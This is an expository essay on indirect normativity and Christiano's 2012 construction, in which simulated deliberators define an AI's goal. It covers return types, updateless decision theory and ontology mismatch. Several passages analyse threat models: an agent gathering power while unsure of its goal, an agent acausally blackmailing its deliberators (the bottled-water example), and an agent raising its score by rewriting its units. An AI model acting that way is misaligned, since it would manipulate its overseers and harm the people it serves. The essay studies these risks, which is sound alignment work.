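# What the output of a simulated deliberation refers to when it defines an AI's goal

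## A goal defined by people thinking in a simulation

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing an artificial intelligence's goal in which designers specify a way to find out what the system should value, rather than specifying the values themselves. The method is usually a long period of reflection by one or more people under favourable conditions, and the designers build the system to pursue whatever that reflection would conclude. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a definition that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

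One reason to have simulated people define an AI's goal is that it is hard for programmers to define it directly. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness or consent, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote either would have to define it in terms the machine already handles, and get the exceptions right. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are hard to specify and pointed to theories of ideal preference, which are based on what people would want after reflection.

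Bostrom's further reason was that people may not know what they want. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that a guess about values based on today's understanding would probably contain deep mistakes. A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, could help choose the values and might recognize mistakes that people miss. Such mistakes would matter a great deal because a system with a decisive advantage over everyone else would shape the future according to whatever values its makers had installed.

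Reflection changes what people want, even on a small scale. *Normative Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

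### Christiano's construction of 2012

Yudkowsky described his proposal in prose. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, published on his blog Ordinary Ideas, Paul Christiano (2012) set out to state a goal of this kind mathematically, precisely enough that a computer with unlimited time could work it out. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. But to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it with no caveats or restrictions.

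*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes a construction in which researchers record in high resolution what reaches a real person and how the person responds. The definition then refers to the simplest mathematical system that matches the recording. Nobody has to find that system, because the definition only requires that a search for it have a definite answer, and a search through all possible programs, shortest first, would eventually reach one.

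Next, the definition places this model of a person in an imaginary room with an idealised computer that runs any program to the end, however long it takes. Before turning to the question of what is valuable, the person can use the computer to build pleasant surroundings, make copies of himself to work with, and bring in other people, either from recordings of them or by simulating whole worlds like Earth. They can then all think about the question for centuries of subjective time. At the end they write down an answer, and the AI in the real world has to act on it.

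From here on, "the deliberators" are the simulated person and anyone he brings in. "The agent" is the AI that acts in the real world. "The goal definition" is the entire specification, from the recording of the person to the rule for using the answer.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano looked back on the post and separated two ideas in it. The first was modelling a person from observed inputs and outputs, which he thought later work had mostly superseded. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was working out someone's considered values by looking at what that person would actually do in a favourable environment. He called this "explicit" extrapolation. The same approach can therefore be used with different deliberators. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, for instance, Christiano modelled enlightened judgment as a person who can put questions to a machine that perfectly imitates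 how the same person would answer if they had a machine of the same kind to consult.

The construction is attractive partly because moral philosophy is slow and people who build a powerful AI may be in a hurry. The people in the simulation can do the philosophy without a deadline.

Critics doubt that the hand-over keeps the designers' own judgments out of the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives hunger as an example. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. Whoever builds the model has to decide, and the decision could alter the conclusion centuries later. The same is true of the choice of person and the length of the simulation. This is a serious objection to any claim that the construction is neutral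 about values, but it concerns only the quality of the deliberators' answer. Even if their wisdom were beyond doubt, they would still have to put the answer in a form that the agent can use.

### Acting on an answer that nobody has computed

The agent only has to form beliefs about what the result of the simulation would be. It never runs the simulation, and no physical computer could, because the definition calls for a search through all programs and a machine without limits.

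An agent can have reasonable beliefs about what the simulated deliberators would conclude without running the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares their output to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. A mathematician can still say a lot about that number. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that bound is prime. A sensible person would put the probability that the exact count is even at about a half, although arithmetic alone determines the answer. Uncertainty about the result of a computation one has not carried out is called logical uncertainty. The agent has this kind of uncertainty about the deliberators. It may have no idea how their final text would read and still be nearly certain that they would condemn torture.

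An agent might not be able to reach such conclusions. Suppose the designers replace the recording of the person with a cryptographic hash of it, a short scrambled string from which nobody can recover the original in practice. A computer with unlimited power could recover it by trying every possibility, so the revised definition still specifies the same goal. But an agent with only the hash could infer nothing about the person, including what the person thinks of torture. The usual reply is that the agent also lives among people who predict one another fairly well, so it can draw on their understanding or ask them. That seems right, but it works only if the agent recognises that the mathematical object in its goal definition is related to the people around it.

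Getting this wrong matters even if the agent would eventually work out the answer. While an agent is very unsure of its goal, it has a reason to gather computing power to find out more, and in doing so it could badly damage things the deliberators would have told it to protect.

The design should also prevent the agent from influencing the deliberators. Their simulation takes no input from the real world, so the agent has no way to threaten or flatter them. *Superintelligence 21* describes a related contrast between two kinds of learning system whose owner calls some of their actions "friendly". A system that seeks to hear the word has a motive to trick the owner into saying it, whereas one that treats the word as evidence about something else gains nothing from the trick, which only makes the evidence worse. The agent in Christiano's construction should resemble the second kind, because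 changing someone's mind in the real world doesn't alter the result of a fixed computation. However, the deliberators have unlimited computing power and may use it to simulate the agent, in which case the agent's choices could affect what they return. This possibility is central to the dispute over having them return a single number.

### Utility, expected utility and ontology

To say what it means for the agent to act on an answer takes some standard vocabulary. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent is rarely sure how the world will turn out, so it compares actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability. For an action a and possible worlds w,

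EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w),

where P(w | a) is the probability of the world w if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

The average does not always exist. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. On assumptions he thought mostly plausible, he showed that the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utilities can grow without bound. A goal definition can avoid this by keeping utilities within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

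Suppose a village lacks safe water, and an agent can either build a well, which has a 0.8 probability of providing it, or ship bottled water, which has a 0.6 probability. The deliberators care only whether the village has safe water. If a world where it does has utility 1 and a world where it doesn't has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.8 for the well and 0.6 for the bottled water, so under the formula the agent should build the well.

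The agent may also be unsure what the deliberators would conclude. In this example, it gives probability 0.9 to the conclusion they would in fact reach and 0.1 to the mistaken hypothesis that they would care only about leaving the groundwater alone, which would make shipping bottles worth 1 and drilling worth 0. The well then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the bottles score 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The well still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The agent would ship the bottles if it gave the groundwater hypothesis a probability above one sixth. The same sum covers uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the deliberators, and an agent can act reasonably under both. The sum assumes that the agent's choice is not evidence about what the deliberators conclude.

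It also assumes that the agent can tell which worlds contain safe water. Every model of the world describes it using some set of states, objects and properties, called the model's ontology. A village council's ontology includes wells, families and illnesses, while a hydrologist's includes pressures, flow rates and arsenic concentrations. An advanced AI might use an ontology that resembles neither.

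### What the deliberators hand back

For the agent to use what the deliberators return, three parts of the goal definition have to fit together. The first is the return type, the kind of object the deliberators must hand back. The second is the reading rule, a fixed procedure that turns the returned text or bits into something the agent can maximise. The third is the agent's own model of the world, because the reading rule's output has to connect to it somewhere.

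The same reflection about the village could end in any of these returns:

- **A number.** The deliberators simulate the agent and its surroundings, see what it does, and return 0.8 if it builds the well or 0.6 if it ships the bottles.
- **A function over worlds.** The deliberators return a rule that gives 1 to any world in which the village has safe water and 0 to any other world.
- **A function over actions.** The deliberators return a list that gives 0.8 to building the well and 0.6 to shipping the bottles.

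Christiano defined both kinds of function in a later post on Arbital, *Indirect decision theory*. One gives how good he would judge a possible world to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the other does the same for a possible action. He argued that either could serve as an AI's target, as long as the AI can estimate the result of the reflection.

In the village, all the returns favour the well, but they differ in what the deliberators and the agent need to know. If the deliberators return a function over worlds, they don't need to know anything about drilling, but the agent must be able to recognise safe water when its model predicts some. If they return a function over actions, they have to estimate the chances of success themselves, and the agent could follow their scores without any concept of safe water. To return a number that depends on what the agent does, they must be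 able to predict the agent.

The deliberators' output, the rule for reading it and the agent's model of the world can also fail to fit together. Suppose the deliberators return the text of a program that scores worlds, but the reading rule treats any text as the digits of one long number. The agent then formally has a goal, but the number is the same whether or not it builds the well, so it has no reason to prefer either. QACI, a proposal from 2022 and 2023 that defines a goal by the answer a past user would have given to a different question, needs a reading rule for the same reason. Now suppose the rule does run the program on the agent's description of the world. The program searches for a village, finds only pressures and concentrations, and returns 0 for every world. The agent is again indifferent, this time because of an ontology mismatch, meaning that the deliberators' concepts have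 no clear counterpart in the agent's model.

The deliberators cannot directly revise the reading rule from inside the simulation, because the agent uses that rule to interpret their revisions. The designers have to settle the rule, along with the return type, before the agent starts to act. The deliberators can revise almost anything else as they reflect, including their view of what value is.

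## Returning a single number

In the online discussion that followed his 2012 post, Christiano explained that the deliberators could do whatever they liked in the simulation, including simulating the agent, and would return a number at the end. The agent's goal would be to make that number as high as possible.

Christiano's goal for the AI is a parameterless utility, a computation that takes no input, not even a description of a world, and returns one number. He still called it a "utility function", and a participant in the discussion warned that outsiders would misunderstand him.

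An agent can pursue the goal of raising the deliberators' number because its own decision is part of the calculation of that number. This holds even though the program has no inputs and its output depends only on its code. The millionth digit of pi is just as settled, but an agent would waste its time trying to raise it, because the agent's decision plays no part in calculating it.

### How an agent can raise a fixed number

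Suppose the deliberators finish by writing a program that models the world, with the agent in it, and reports how well things go there. The real program would be enormous, but for the village that lacks safe water it comes down to this:

```
def number():
    if agent() == "build the well":
        return 0.8
    if agent() == "ship the bottles":
        return 0.6
```

Here agent() is the agent's own decision procedure, and number() runs a copy of it. The real agent sends nothing to the deliberators, but the copy and the original must give the same answer because they are the same procedure, as two calculators in different rooms show the same result for 17 × 23. If the agent decides to build the well, the copy does too, and the number is 0.8.

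In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described how an agent might choose in such a case. The agent has the source code of both programs. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns this action, then number() returns this value". After the search, it takes the action in the proved statement with the highest value. In the village, it can easily prove that number() returns 0.8 if it builds the well and 0.6 if it ships the bottles, so it builds the well without ever running number().

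One of those statements has a false premise, since the agent doesn't ship the bottles. In standard logic, a false premise makes any "if" statement true, so it is true of this agent that if it ships the bottles, the number is a million. If the agent could prove that, it would ship the bottles and get less than a million. Slepnev argues that this can't happen because the agent acts on the statement with the highest number, and doing so makes the premise true. The conclusion must then also be true, unless the agent's logic is inconsistent. An agent with consistent logic will therefore never find a proof that the number is a million if it ships the bottles.

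The argument depends on the agent not knowing in advance what it will do. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains why this leaves room for a choice. The code determines the number, but the agent usually can't work out what the number is. Statements about the agent's own action are unusual because the agent can make them true by deciding. Once it can rely on one of these statements, it can infer more about the number.

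An agent in Christiano's construction would seldom have proofs to go on, because it would have to guess the outcome of centuries of thought. It would need probabilities. If N is the number and a is an action, the agent would choose the action with the highest value of

E(N | a) = Σ n · P(N = n | a),

where the sum runs over the values n that the number might take. The formula for expected utility in the previous section had a term for possible worlds. This one has none, and the agent's uncertainty about wells and its uncertainty about the deliberators both go into a single probability.

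Replacing proofs with probabilities creates a problem, which a commenter on Slepnev's post illustrated with a small program. In the village, the same problem arises if the agent is nearly certain that the number will be 0.1 if it builds the well and 0.6 if it ships the bottles. It ships the bottles and the number is 0.6, which is 0.2 lower than if it had built the well. Checking the agent's beliefs against the facts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both beliefs are true as "if" statements, the first one only because the agent didn't build the well. The agent therefore needs sensible beliefs about actions it will never take, and a good record of true beliefs doesn't guarantee that it has them.

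### Where the idea came from

The idea that an agent can control abstract computations goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first description of what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai treated an AI as a program S that receives an input and chooses an output, and asked what would follow if S returned one string rather than another. Any program that runs S as a subroutine would receive that string, and so would any program containing a differently written procedure that always gives the same output as S. The AI should choose the output that has the consequences it likes best across all the programs it cares about.

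In Dai's theory, the physical universe is one of these programs, or some other mathematical object with S inside it. The AI's goal is a utility function over the ways the programs could run. Somebody would have to translate human wishes about the physical universe into that form, which Dai listed as a major open problem. He listed another: how an agent gets the beliefs it needs about computations it can't carry out. For the time being, he assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" to supply them.

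Slepnev turned the theory into short programs, one of which represents Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. Slepnev's program runs agent() once for the prediction and once for the choice. Nesov changed the predictor so that it uses a procedure with different code that always gives the same answer as agent(). Anyone who treats the places where agent() appears as the only points of influence will now overlook the prediction and recommend taking both boxes.

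Nesov concluded that a decision problem should be a program with no parameters, and that the agent should work out how the output depends on its choice rather than be given a list of the places where the choice enters. He called this ambient control because the agent's influence doesn't have to come from any particular location. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, a wiki entry with several contributors, Nesov later described such an agent as controlling which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

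This also changes what a preference is. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov described a prototype of preference as "a fixed program that computes utility". By October 2010 he had generalised this to any set of axioms that defines the utility, whether or not they amount to a program. One set of axioms then defines the agent's action and another defines its utility, and neither has to refer to the other. The agent looks for proofs that link them. If it finds enough, it has a function that gives a utility for each action. Textbook decision theory starts from such a function, whereas in Nesov's version most of the agent's work is finding it.

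By the end of 2011 it was clear that a purely mathematical goal of this sort could have physical effects. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a December 2011 post whose author thanked Christiano for ideas, used the universal prior, a probability distribution over all finite strings of bits that is defined in terms of all possible computer programs. In its example, an updateless agent has the goal of making a string that describes the shape of a paperclip as probable as possible under that distribution. Our world and the agent are both among the programs that contribute to the distribution. The post predicted that the agent would notice this and cover the Earth with things that look like paperclips, even though nothing in the goal refers to the Earth.

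The post's author called the idea scary because well-meaning people might try it with a description of a happy brain, and many other human values would be lost. The number in Christiano's construction is of the same general kind, but the deliberators decide what it should depend on.

### What a number makes possible

With a parameterless utility, the designers don't have to define what a world is, which they may not be in a position to do. If they asked for a function over worlds, they would have to decide whether a world is a state at one moment, a whole history, a program, or something nobody has thought of. Without that parameter, the agent doesn't need to give the deliberators a description of anything, so the designers don't need to choose a format for one. The deliberators can decide what a world is during their reflection and build the answer into their final program.

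Nesov said in the 2012 discussion that the designers had to understand from the start how the agent would use the deliberators' output, because nobody could stop the agent afterwards. But he thought insisting on a real-valued utility function was unreasonable when it wasn't even clear what sort of "worlds" the agent should improve. Christiano replied that he thought the number would let the deliberators control the agent's behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging the agent to replace itself thoroughly with a different sort of agent.

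In the village, the deliberators could spend a century designing a better AI and then write a program that returns 1 if the agent builds that AI and hands control to it, and 0 otherwise. Any defect in the original agent would then matter only until the handover. This would suit Christiano's general outlook, since in his later post on Arbital he was not yet convinced that people couldn't leave decision theory itself to an AI. He also pointed out that the simulated people could watch the agent reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it.

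The deliberators can steer the agent this way only as precisely as it can predict them. Nobody runs the simulation, so the agent never sees their design and has to guess what they would reward. It can't guess a 10,000-page blueprint. Deliberators who understood this would reward things that a fairly modest reasoner could anticipate, such as keeping people safe, leaving options open and asking living people for advice.

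Rewarding the agent for how it thinks is even harder. Slepnev's procedure works when the number depends only on the agent's action. Suppose the deliberators return 1 only if the agent builds the well without ever considering the bottles. An agent that compares its options has already failed by the time it learns this, and however carefully it reasons, some other agent will do better. Basing the number on the agent's thoughts would give the deliberators more control, but it could leave the agent with a goal that no general method of choosing can handle.

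Christiano had doubts of his own about whether an updateless agent could make the necessary inferences. To connect the people around it with a mathematical definition, the agent might have to treat its surroundings as a random draw from the universal prior. He wasn't sure that an agent with such a complicated goal would make this assumption. If it did, it might conclude that it was in a simulation whose maker had perverse motives, and behave accordingly. He expected a properly formulated version of the theory to avoid both problems. Years later, when he explained why he had moved to a different formulation, one of his basic concerns was still that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of utility.

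### Could the agent influence the deliberators?

A participant in the 2012 discussion liked how Christiano's account of the number disposed of the question about worlds, but raised an objection. If the agent can control the output of a computation that contains it, perhaps it can also control the people in that computation and get them to return something easy to maximise. The participant called this acausal control, meaning influence that works through one party's predictions of another, without physical contact between them. The participant soon added that this seemed a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the deliberators return.

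The village example shows how this might happen. Before they write their program, the deliberators simulate the agent and find that it has adopted a policy of shipping the bottles if it expects a full score of 1 for shipping them, whether or not they arrive, and otherwise doing nothing. The village gets no help if the deliberators insist on scoring the result, but has a 0.6 probability of safe water if they give in. They care about the village, so they may give in. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that they will, its policy has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, more than the 0.8 it would get for building the well.

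Nesov replied that the agent has no control over the deliberators if they don't listen to it. He compared the situation to a reversed AI box. An AI box is a sealed environment meant to keep a dangerous AI from affecting the world outside, whereas here the people are inside and should keep the AI out. Their simulation should take no input, and they should return their result blindly. They should also not run the agent inside the simulation. Nesov didn't count this as an extra difficulty, because they would have to be equally careful with any other unfriendly AI. The participant who had raised the objection thought this was a good point.

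Christiano only partly agreed. He wrote that once the deliberators were powerful enough, they would let the agent in, because that was how they would control it. Returning a definition of utility that invokes the agent would have the same effect.

Nesov found this hard to follow. He thought the deliberators write a goal and the agent pursues it, and nobody ever lets the agent in. Dai then asked how two arrangements differed. In one, the simulated people return a utility function and the agent maximises it. In the other, they run the function themselves, and the agent tries to maximise the number the simulation returns. In the second arrangement, the function must contain a definition of the agent, either explicitly or because it covers all possible programs, including the agent. Dai suggested that this was what letting the agent in meant.

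Nesov answered with a distinction between the number and the people who prepare its definition. The agent is supposed to control the number. It should have no control over the researchers who decide how the number will be calculated. If p stands for the program the deliberators write, the expected number splits into two parts:

E(N | a) = Σ P(p | a) · E(N | p, a),

where the sum runs over all the programs they might write. The second factor is legitimate influence: given a program that rewards safe water, the agent gets a higher number by providing safe water. The first factor should not depend on a at all. When it does, as with the threat about the bottles, the agent can gain by changing what the deliberators ask for.

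Dai thought Christiano would regard Nesov's distinction as a safety rule that the deliberators could drop once they had enough theory to do so safely. They might then simulate the agent partially, or reason about what it would do under each of the programs they were considering. Dai also suggested that the program they settled on needn't express human values, as long as it caused the agent to turn itself into an AI that did.

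Nesov's distinction seems right, and the deliberators can respect it while still including the agent in their program. They can write a program that simulates the world and returns 1 if the village has safe water, then hand it over without looking at the result. The agent's choice then affects the result but not the deliberators. However, this gives up much of the detailed control that made the number attractive. To reward the agent for becoming a particular kind of successor, the deliberators would want to know how it responds to different rewards, and tailoring the program more closely to the agent's behaviour gives that behaviour more opportunity to shape the program.

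Banning simulations of the agent wouldn't be enough either. The essay *acausal normalcy* argues that parties with no causal contact can reach agreement more efficiently by writing out arguments or proofs about each other than by simulating each other. Deliberators who prove theorems about the agent's policy let that policy influence them, even if they never run the agent. To be safe, they would have to avoid predicting the agent by any method until they could trust themselves with the answer.

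The deliberators could also refuse to respond to threats. If the agent is sure they would never give in, its policy about the bottles is worth 0 and it builds the well. This requires the deliberators to commit to refusing regardless of what they learn about the agent, and the agent to know that they have. In a later discussion of blackmail and indirect normativity, Yudkowsky said that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmail doesn't work. He thought this was a problem for any AI that takes the logical consequences of its decisions into account, including one with a directly specified goal. So the problem may not count against indirect normativity in particular, but it is a reason not to have the deliberators study the agent until someone has solved the problem.

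### The scheme as a trade

Dai proposed another view of the construction, as a trade between the agent and the simulated people. The agent has power over our world but cares only about a computation. The simulated people and their descendants decide what that computation returns, and they care a great deal about our world but have no power over it. The agent can therefore turn our world into a utopia in exchange for the deliberators returning a high number.

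Dai had earlier used the name "Instrumentally Friendly AI" for a system that treats people well because of such a bargain. Those who had previously discussed bargains between AIs in different possible worlds had assumed that humanity would get at most a small share of any world run by an unfriendly AI. Dai thought people might get nearly all of such a world if the AI's decision procedure and utility function were chosen carefully, and that such an AI might then be worth building on purpose.

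The terms are unusually good for both sides because, unlike in most trades, neither gives up anything it would like to keep. The agent has no use of its own for our world, and the deliberators lose nothing by returning a high number. Even the threat about the bottles arose only because the deliberators scored the result, so that an honest agent would get 0.8 for doing its best. If they returned 1 whenever the agent took the best action available, the agent would have nothing to gain from a threat, but they would have to work out for themselves which action was best.

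The trade also shows that the agent has no other reason to treat anyone well. If it concluded that the deliberators would return the same number whatever it did, it would be indifferent to what happens to us. And if the deliberators came to care more about themselves than about people outside, they could ask for something else in return.

A participant in the 2012 discussion, who also described the agent as caring only about the simulated world, was not very worried that the agent would wreck our world before it understood its goal. The participant reasoned that if it could figure out that taking over our world would serve its preferences, it could probably also figure out that it should do so without destroying anything. The participant was more concerned that an agent starting with a realistic amount of computing power would fail to do anything.

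This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the first of the two conclusions is easier to reach. An agent can conclude that more resources would help it even if it knows nothing about the deliberators. It can conclude that the deliberators would object to the destruction of a city only if it knows that they think like the people in the city.

### Whether one number is enough

Nesov had a more basic doubt about Christiano's reply. He expected that nobody could make a self-contained abstract map of the world, or of human value, which has the world as one of its aspects. He thought the solution had to include the process of making observations. This seems to be a serious problem for the deliberators, because their simulation is closed. The recorded person remembers a good deal about Earth up to the recording but can learn nothing about what happened afterwards.

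Part of the answer is that the agent can make the observations. In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov himself described how a theory of constant programs can include observations. The agent makes a single choice, which is a plan that specifies an action for each observation. Suppose the groundwater under the village is clean with probability 0.8, and a well provides safe water if and only if it is. Shipping bottles succeeds with probability 0.6 either way. The agent can test the groundwater, then build the well if it is clean and ship the bottles if it isn't. The deliberators don't know the test result, but their program can simulate both possibilities, let the simulated agent see a different test result in each, and average the outcomes by probability. The number is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is higher than the 0.8 for the well or the 0.6 for the bottles without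 the test.

The program still has to give the possibilities reasonable weights. In the example, someone had to give clean groundwater a weight of 0.8. For the real world, the deliberators would have to cover every way that events might have gone since the recording and every physical theory that might be true. If their program gave almost all its weight to worlds unlike ours, the agent's conduct here would hardly affect the number, and the agent would plan for those other worlds to our detriment. Unlimited computing power lets the deliberators include a vast range of worlds, but they would still have to decide how much each should count, so Nesov's doubt is only partly answered.

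He also asked what kind of number it should be, and why a real number should be able to express all the comparisons that matter. He said he didn't know enough to assume that it could. His own 2010 version of preference let utility be any mathematical structure, provided the agent could rank the possible values. A ranking is enough when the agent can prove what each action leads to, but not when it is uncertain. Suppose the village prefers a full supply of water to just enough to drink, and prefers just enough to drink to none. This ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should choose guaranteed drinking water or an even chance between a full supply and none. Assigning a number to each outcome does determine it, if the agent goes by expected values.

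Dai's original post used expected values to handle mathematical uncertainty, but only as a placeholder until someone found out whether this was right. If the deliberation returns a single number, the designers have to build that placeholder into the agent before it starts. The deliberators might later discover a better rule and reward the agent for replacing itself with a successor that follows it, but the original agent would still decide whether to replace itself by comparing expected values.

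## Returning a utility function over worlds or histories

The deliberators can leave the observing to the agent if they return a function instead of a number. The agent can go on learning about the real world and work out which worlds its actions are likely to bring about. On Arbital, Christiano wrote U(w) for the value that the function gives to a world w, and he would like a powerful AI to take the action a that makes

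E[U(w) | do(a)]

as large as possible. This is the expected utility of a, with "do(a)" standing for the AI's doing a.

In the village, the deliberators have so far cared only about safe water. After longer thought, they might rate a working well above a supply of bottles, which keeps the village dependent on deliveries. They might rate a well that brings up arsenic below having no new supply, because people would drink from it.

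| Action | World that results | Probability | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the well | The groundwater is clean | 0.8 | 1 |
| Build the well | The groundwater contains arsenic | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ship the bottles | The bottles arrive | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ship the bottles | The bottles go missing | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The expected utility of the well is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For the bottles it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the agent builds the well. If a survey lowers the probability of clean groundwater to 0.6 before work starts, the well has an expected utility of 0.6 and the agent ships the bottles. The deliberators don't have to know about the survey, because their function stays the same and only the agent's probabilities change. This largely answers Nesov's worry that people in a closed simulation can't make observations.

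### What the agent needs besides the function

Christiano pointed out that he hadn't specified a probability distribution over worlds or explained how to interpret "do(a)". The deliberators and the agent also need a common set of worlds, because the agent has to apply U to the same objects it assigns probabilities to. If the designers chose a format for worlds that left out dissolved minerals, the deliberators couldn't give the first two rows of the table different values.

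If the probabilities come from the agent, its false beliefs can harm the village even if its values are good. An agent that is wrongly confident that the groundwater is safe will drill into arsenic while maximising the function that the deliberators returned. The deliberators could reduce this risk by returning a prior along with U. The prior would give the probabilities that the agent should start from before it has any evidence, and the agent would update them as it made observations.

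The meaning of "do(a)" can change the decision too. Suppose the district office tends to send agents that like drilling to places with clean groundwater. If this agent decides to drill, its decision is evidence that the groundwater is clean, and raises the probability of that from 0.8 to 0.95, but drilling doesn't make the groundwater cleaner. Suppose also that the bottles have a 0.9 chance of arriving, and that only safe water matters. With the same U, an agent that treats its own decision as evidence will build the well (0.95 against 0.9), while an agent that counts only what its action causes will ship the bottles (0.9 against 0.8).

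Christiano wanted to leave such questions to an AI, which was his reason for considering a score for each action instead.

### What counts as a world

A "world" could mean a state, the arrangement of everything at a single moment. A state leaves out how things came to be that way. In one history, the villagers discuss the well and agree to it. In another, the agent drugs them, drills the well, and removes every trace of what it did, including their memories. If both histories end in the same state, a function over states must give them the same value. The designers would also have to choose which moment to evaluate, or a rule for adding up the values of many moments. A function over world histories avoids both problems, and deliberators who care only about the final state can still write one that ignores everything before it.

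However, a purely physical history is hard to score. If it lists particle positions, the deliberators' function has to identify the village and its water from those positions. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, pointed out that if the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector.

Dai's decision theory uses programs instead. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he gave an AI a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on, any of which might be our universe, and a utility function over lists of the form ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩. Here E₁ is an execution history of P₁, a record of everything that happens as the program runs, and E₂ is an execution history of P₂. If what the AI wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its utility function can be a weighted sum,

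U(E₁, E₂, …) = Σ pᵢ · uᵢ(Eᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight of program i and uᵢ scores the way it runs. In the village, P₁ might have clean groundwater and a weight of 0.8, and P₂ arsenic and a weight of 0.2.

Some preferences don't fit this formula. The deliberators might want the village to have safe water in at least one of the two programs, as insurance against total failure. If safe water in either program alone is worth 1, a weighted sum gives 2 for safe water in both, but these deliberators would still give it 1. Dai's more general form, a single function over the whole list, can represent this preference.

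In Dai's scheme, the weights are part of the AI's preferences, so the deliberators could return them too. The AI can still learn, though its weights and utility function never change. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Its goal is the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out, so it should predict red with a probability equal to the proportion of red among the remaining balls. This is 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball.

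*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) restated the scheme more formally. Each program comes with a set of execution histories that neither the algorithm nor its writers have ruled out. A program with no random steps and no input can run in only one way, so any other histories in its set are impossible, although nobody may have worked out which ones they are. Deliberators who defined a utility function over these sets would therefore have to assign values to impossible histories, including all those in which the agent makes a choice that it will never make.

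Whichever domain the designers choose, the agent will work with descriptions, and one world can have many. A hydrologist can measure depth in metres or feet. Two programs can simulate the same valley with different code, and their execution histories may look nothing alike. The deliberators' function has to give every description of a world the same value. If d(e) is the world that a description e describes, then

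U(e₁) = U(e₂) whenever d(e₁) = d(e₂).

Suppose the function breaks this rule by treating feet as metres, so it gives a working well 0.5 when the depth is in feet and 1 when it is in metres. An agent that uses feet then scores the well at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and ships the bottles instead, because they score at least 0.6. An agent with the same beliefs that uses metres builds the well. An agent that could choose its units might raise its expected utility by rewriting its notes, without helping the village.

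The deliberators can guard against this by converting every description to a standard form before scoring it. This is easy for lengths in metres and feet but much harder for programs, because no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always produce the same output.

### A preference that no program can compute

Even with an agreed set of worlds, the deliberators can't express every preference as a program that scores complete worlds. In Demski's example, someone can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world is an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day.

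A program could read the string until it found a 1 and then return 10. But if the string is all zeros, this program will never stop. No other program can solve the problem, because to return even a rough value for the all-zero world, it has to stop reading after some finite number of digits, say 1,000. It will then return the same value for a world in which the person first presses the button on day 1,001, even though the right value is −10 for the all-zero world and 10 for the other. Deliberators who wanted the village to get safe water eventually, and didn't mind when, would face the same difficulty.

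Demski recognised that some people would welcome this result because it rules out preferences that lead to paradox. On any given day, waiting one more day to press the button does no harm, but a person who always reasons this way never presses it. The deliberators could also care slightly less about each later day. If a press on day t is worth 20 × 0.99^t − 10, distant days hardly matter and a program can calculate the value to any desired accuracy. But the deliberators would then be changing what they want to suit the return type.

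The restriction also depends on the reading rule, since it applies only if the rule runs the returned text as a program. If the rule also accepted mathematical definitions, the deliberators could write "10 if the string contains a 1, otherwise −10", and the agent could estimate how likely each case was. The agent in Christiano's construction already has to reason about quantities it can't calculate.

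### Attaching utility to events

Demski's own suggestion was to stop treating complete worlds as basic. He turned to the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which probabilities and utilities attach to events, such as the village having safe water next spring. A world would be an event so specific that it settled every question, and the framework doesn't require any such event to exist. It does require the utility of an event to agree with the utilities of the cases that make it up. If A and B can't both happen,

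U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, the event "the agent builds the well" divides into a case with clean groundwater and a case with arsenic, so the event's utility is again 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The agent can start with broad events and divide them further only when a decision requires more detail, so it never has to evaluate a whole universe.

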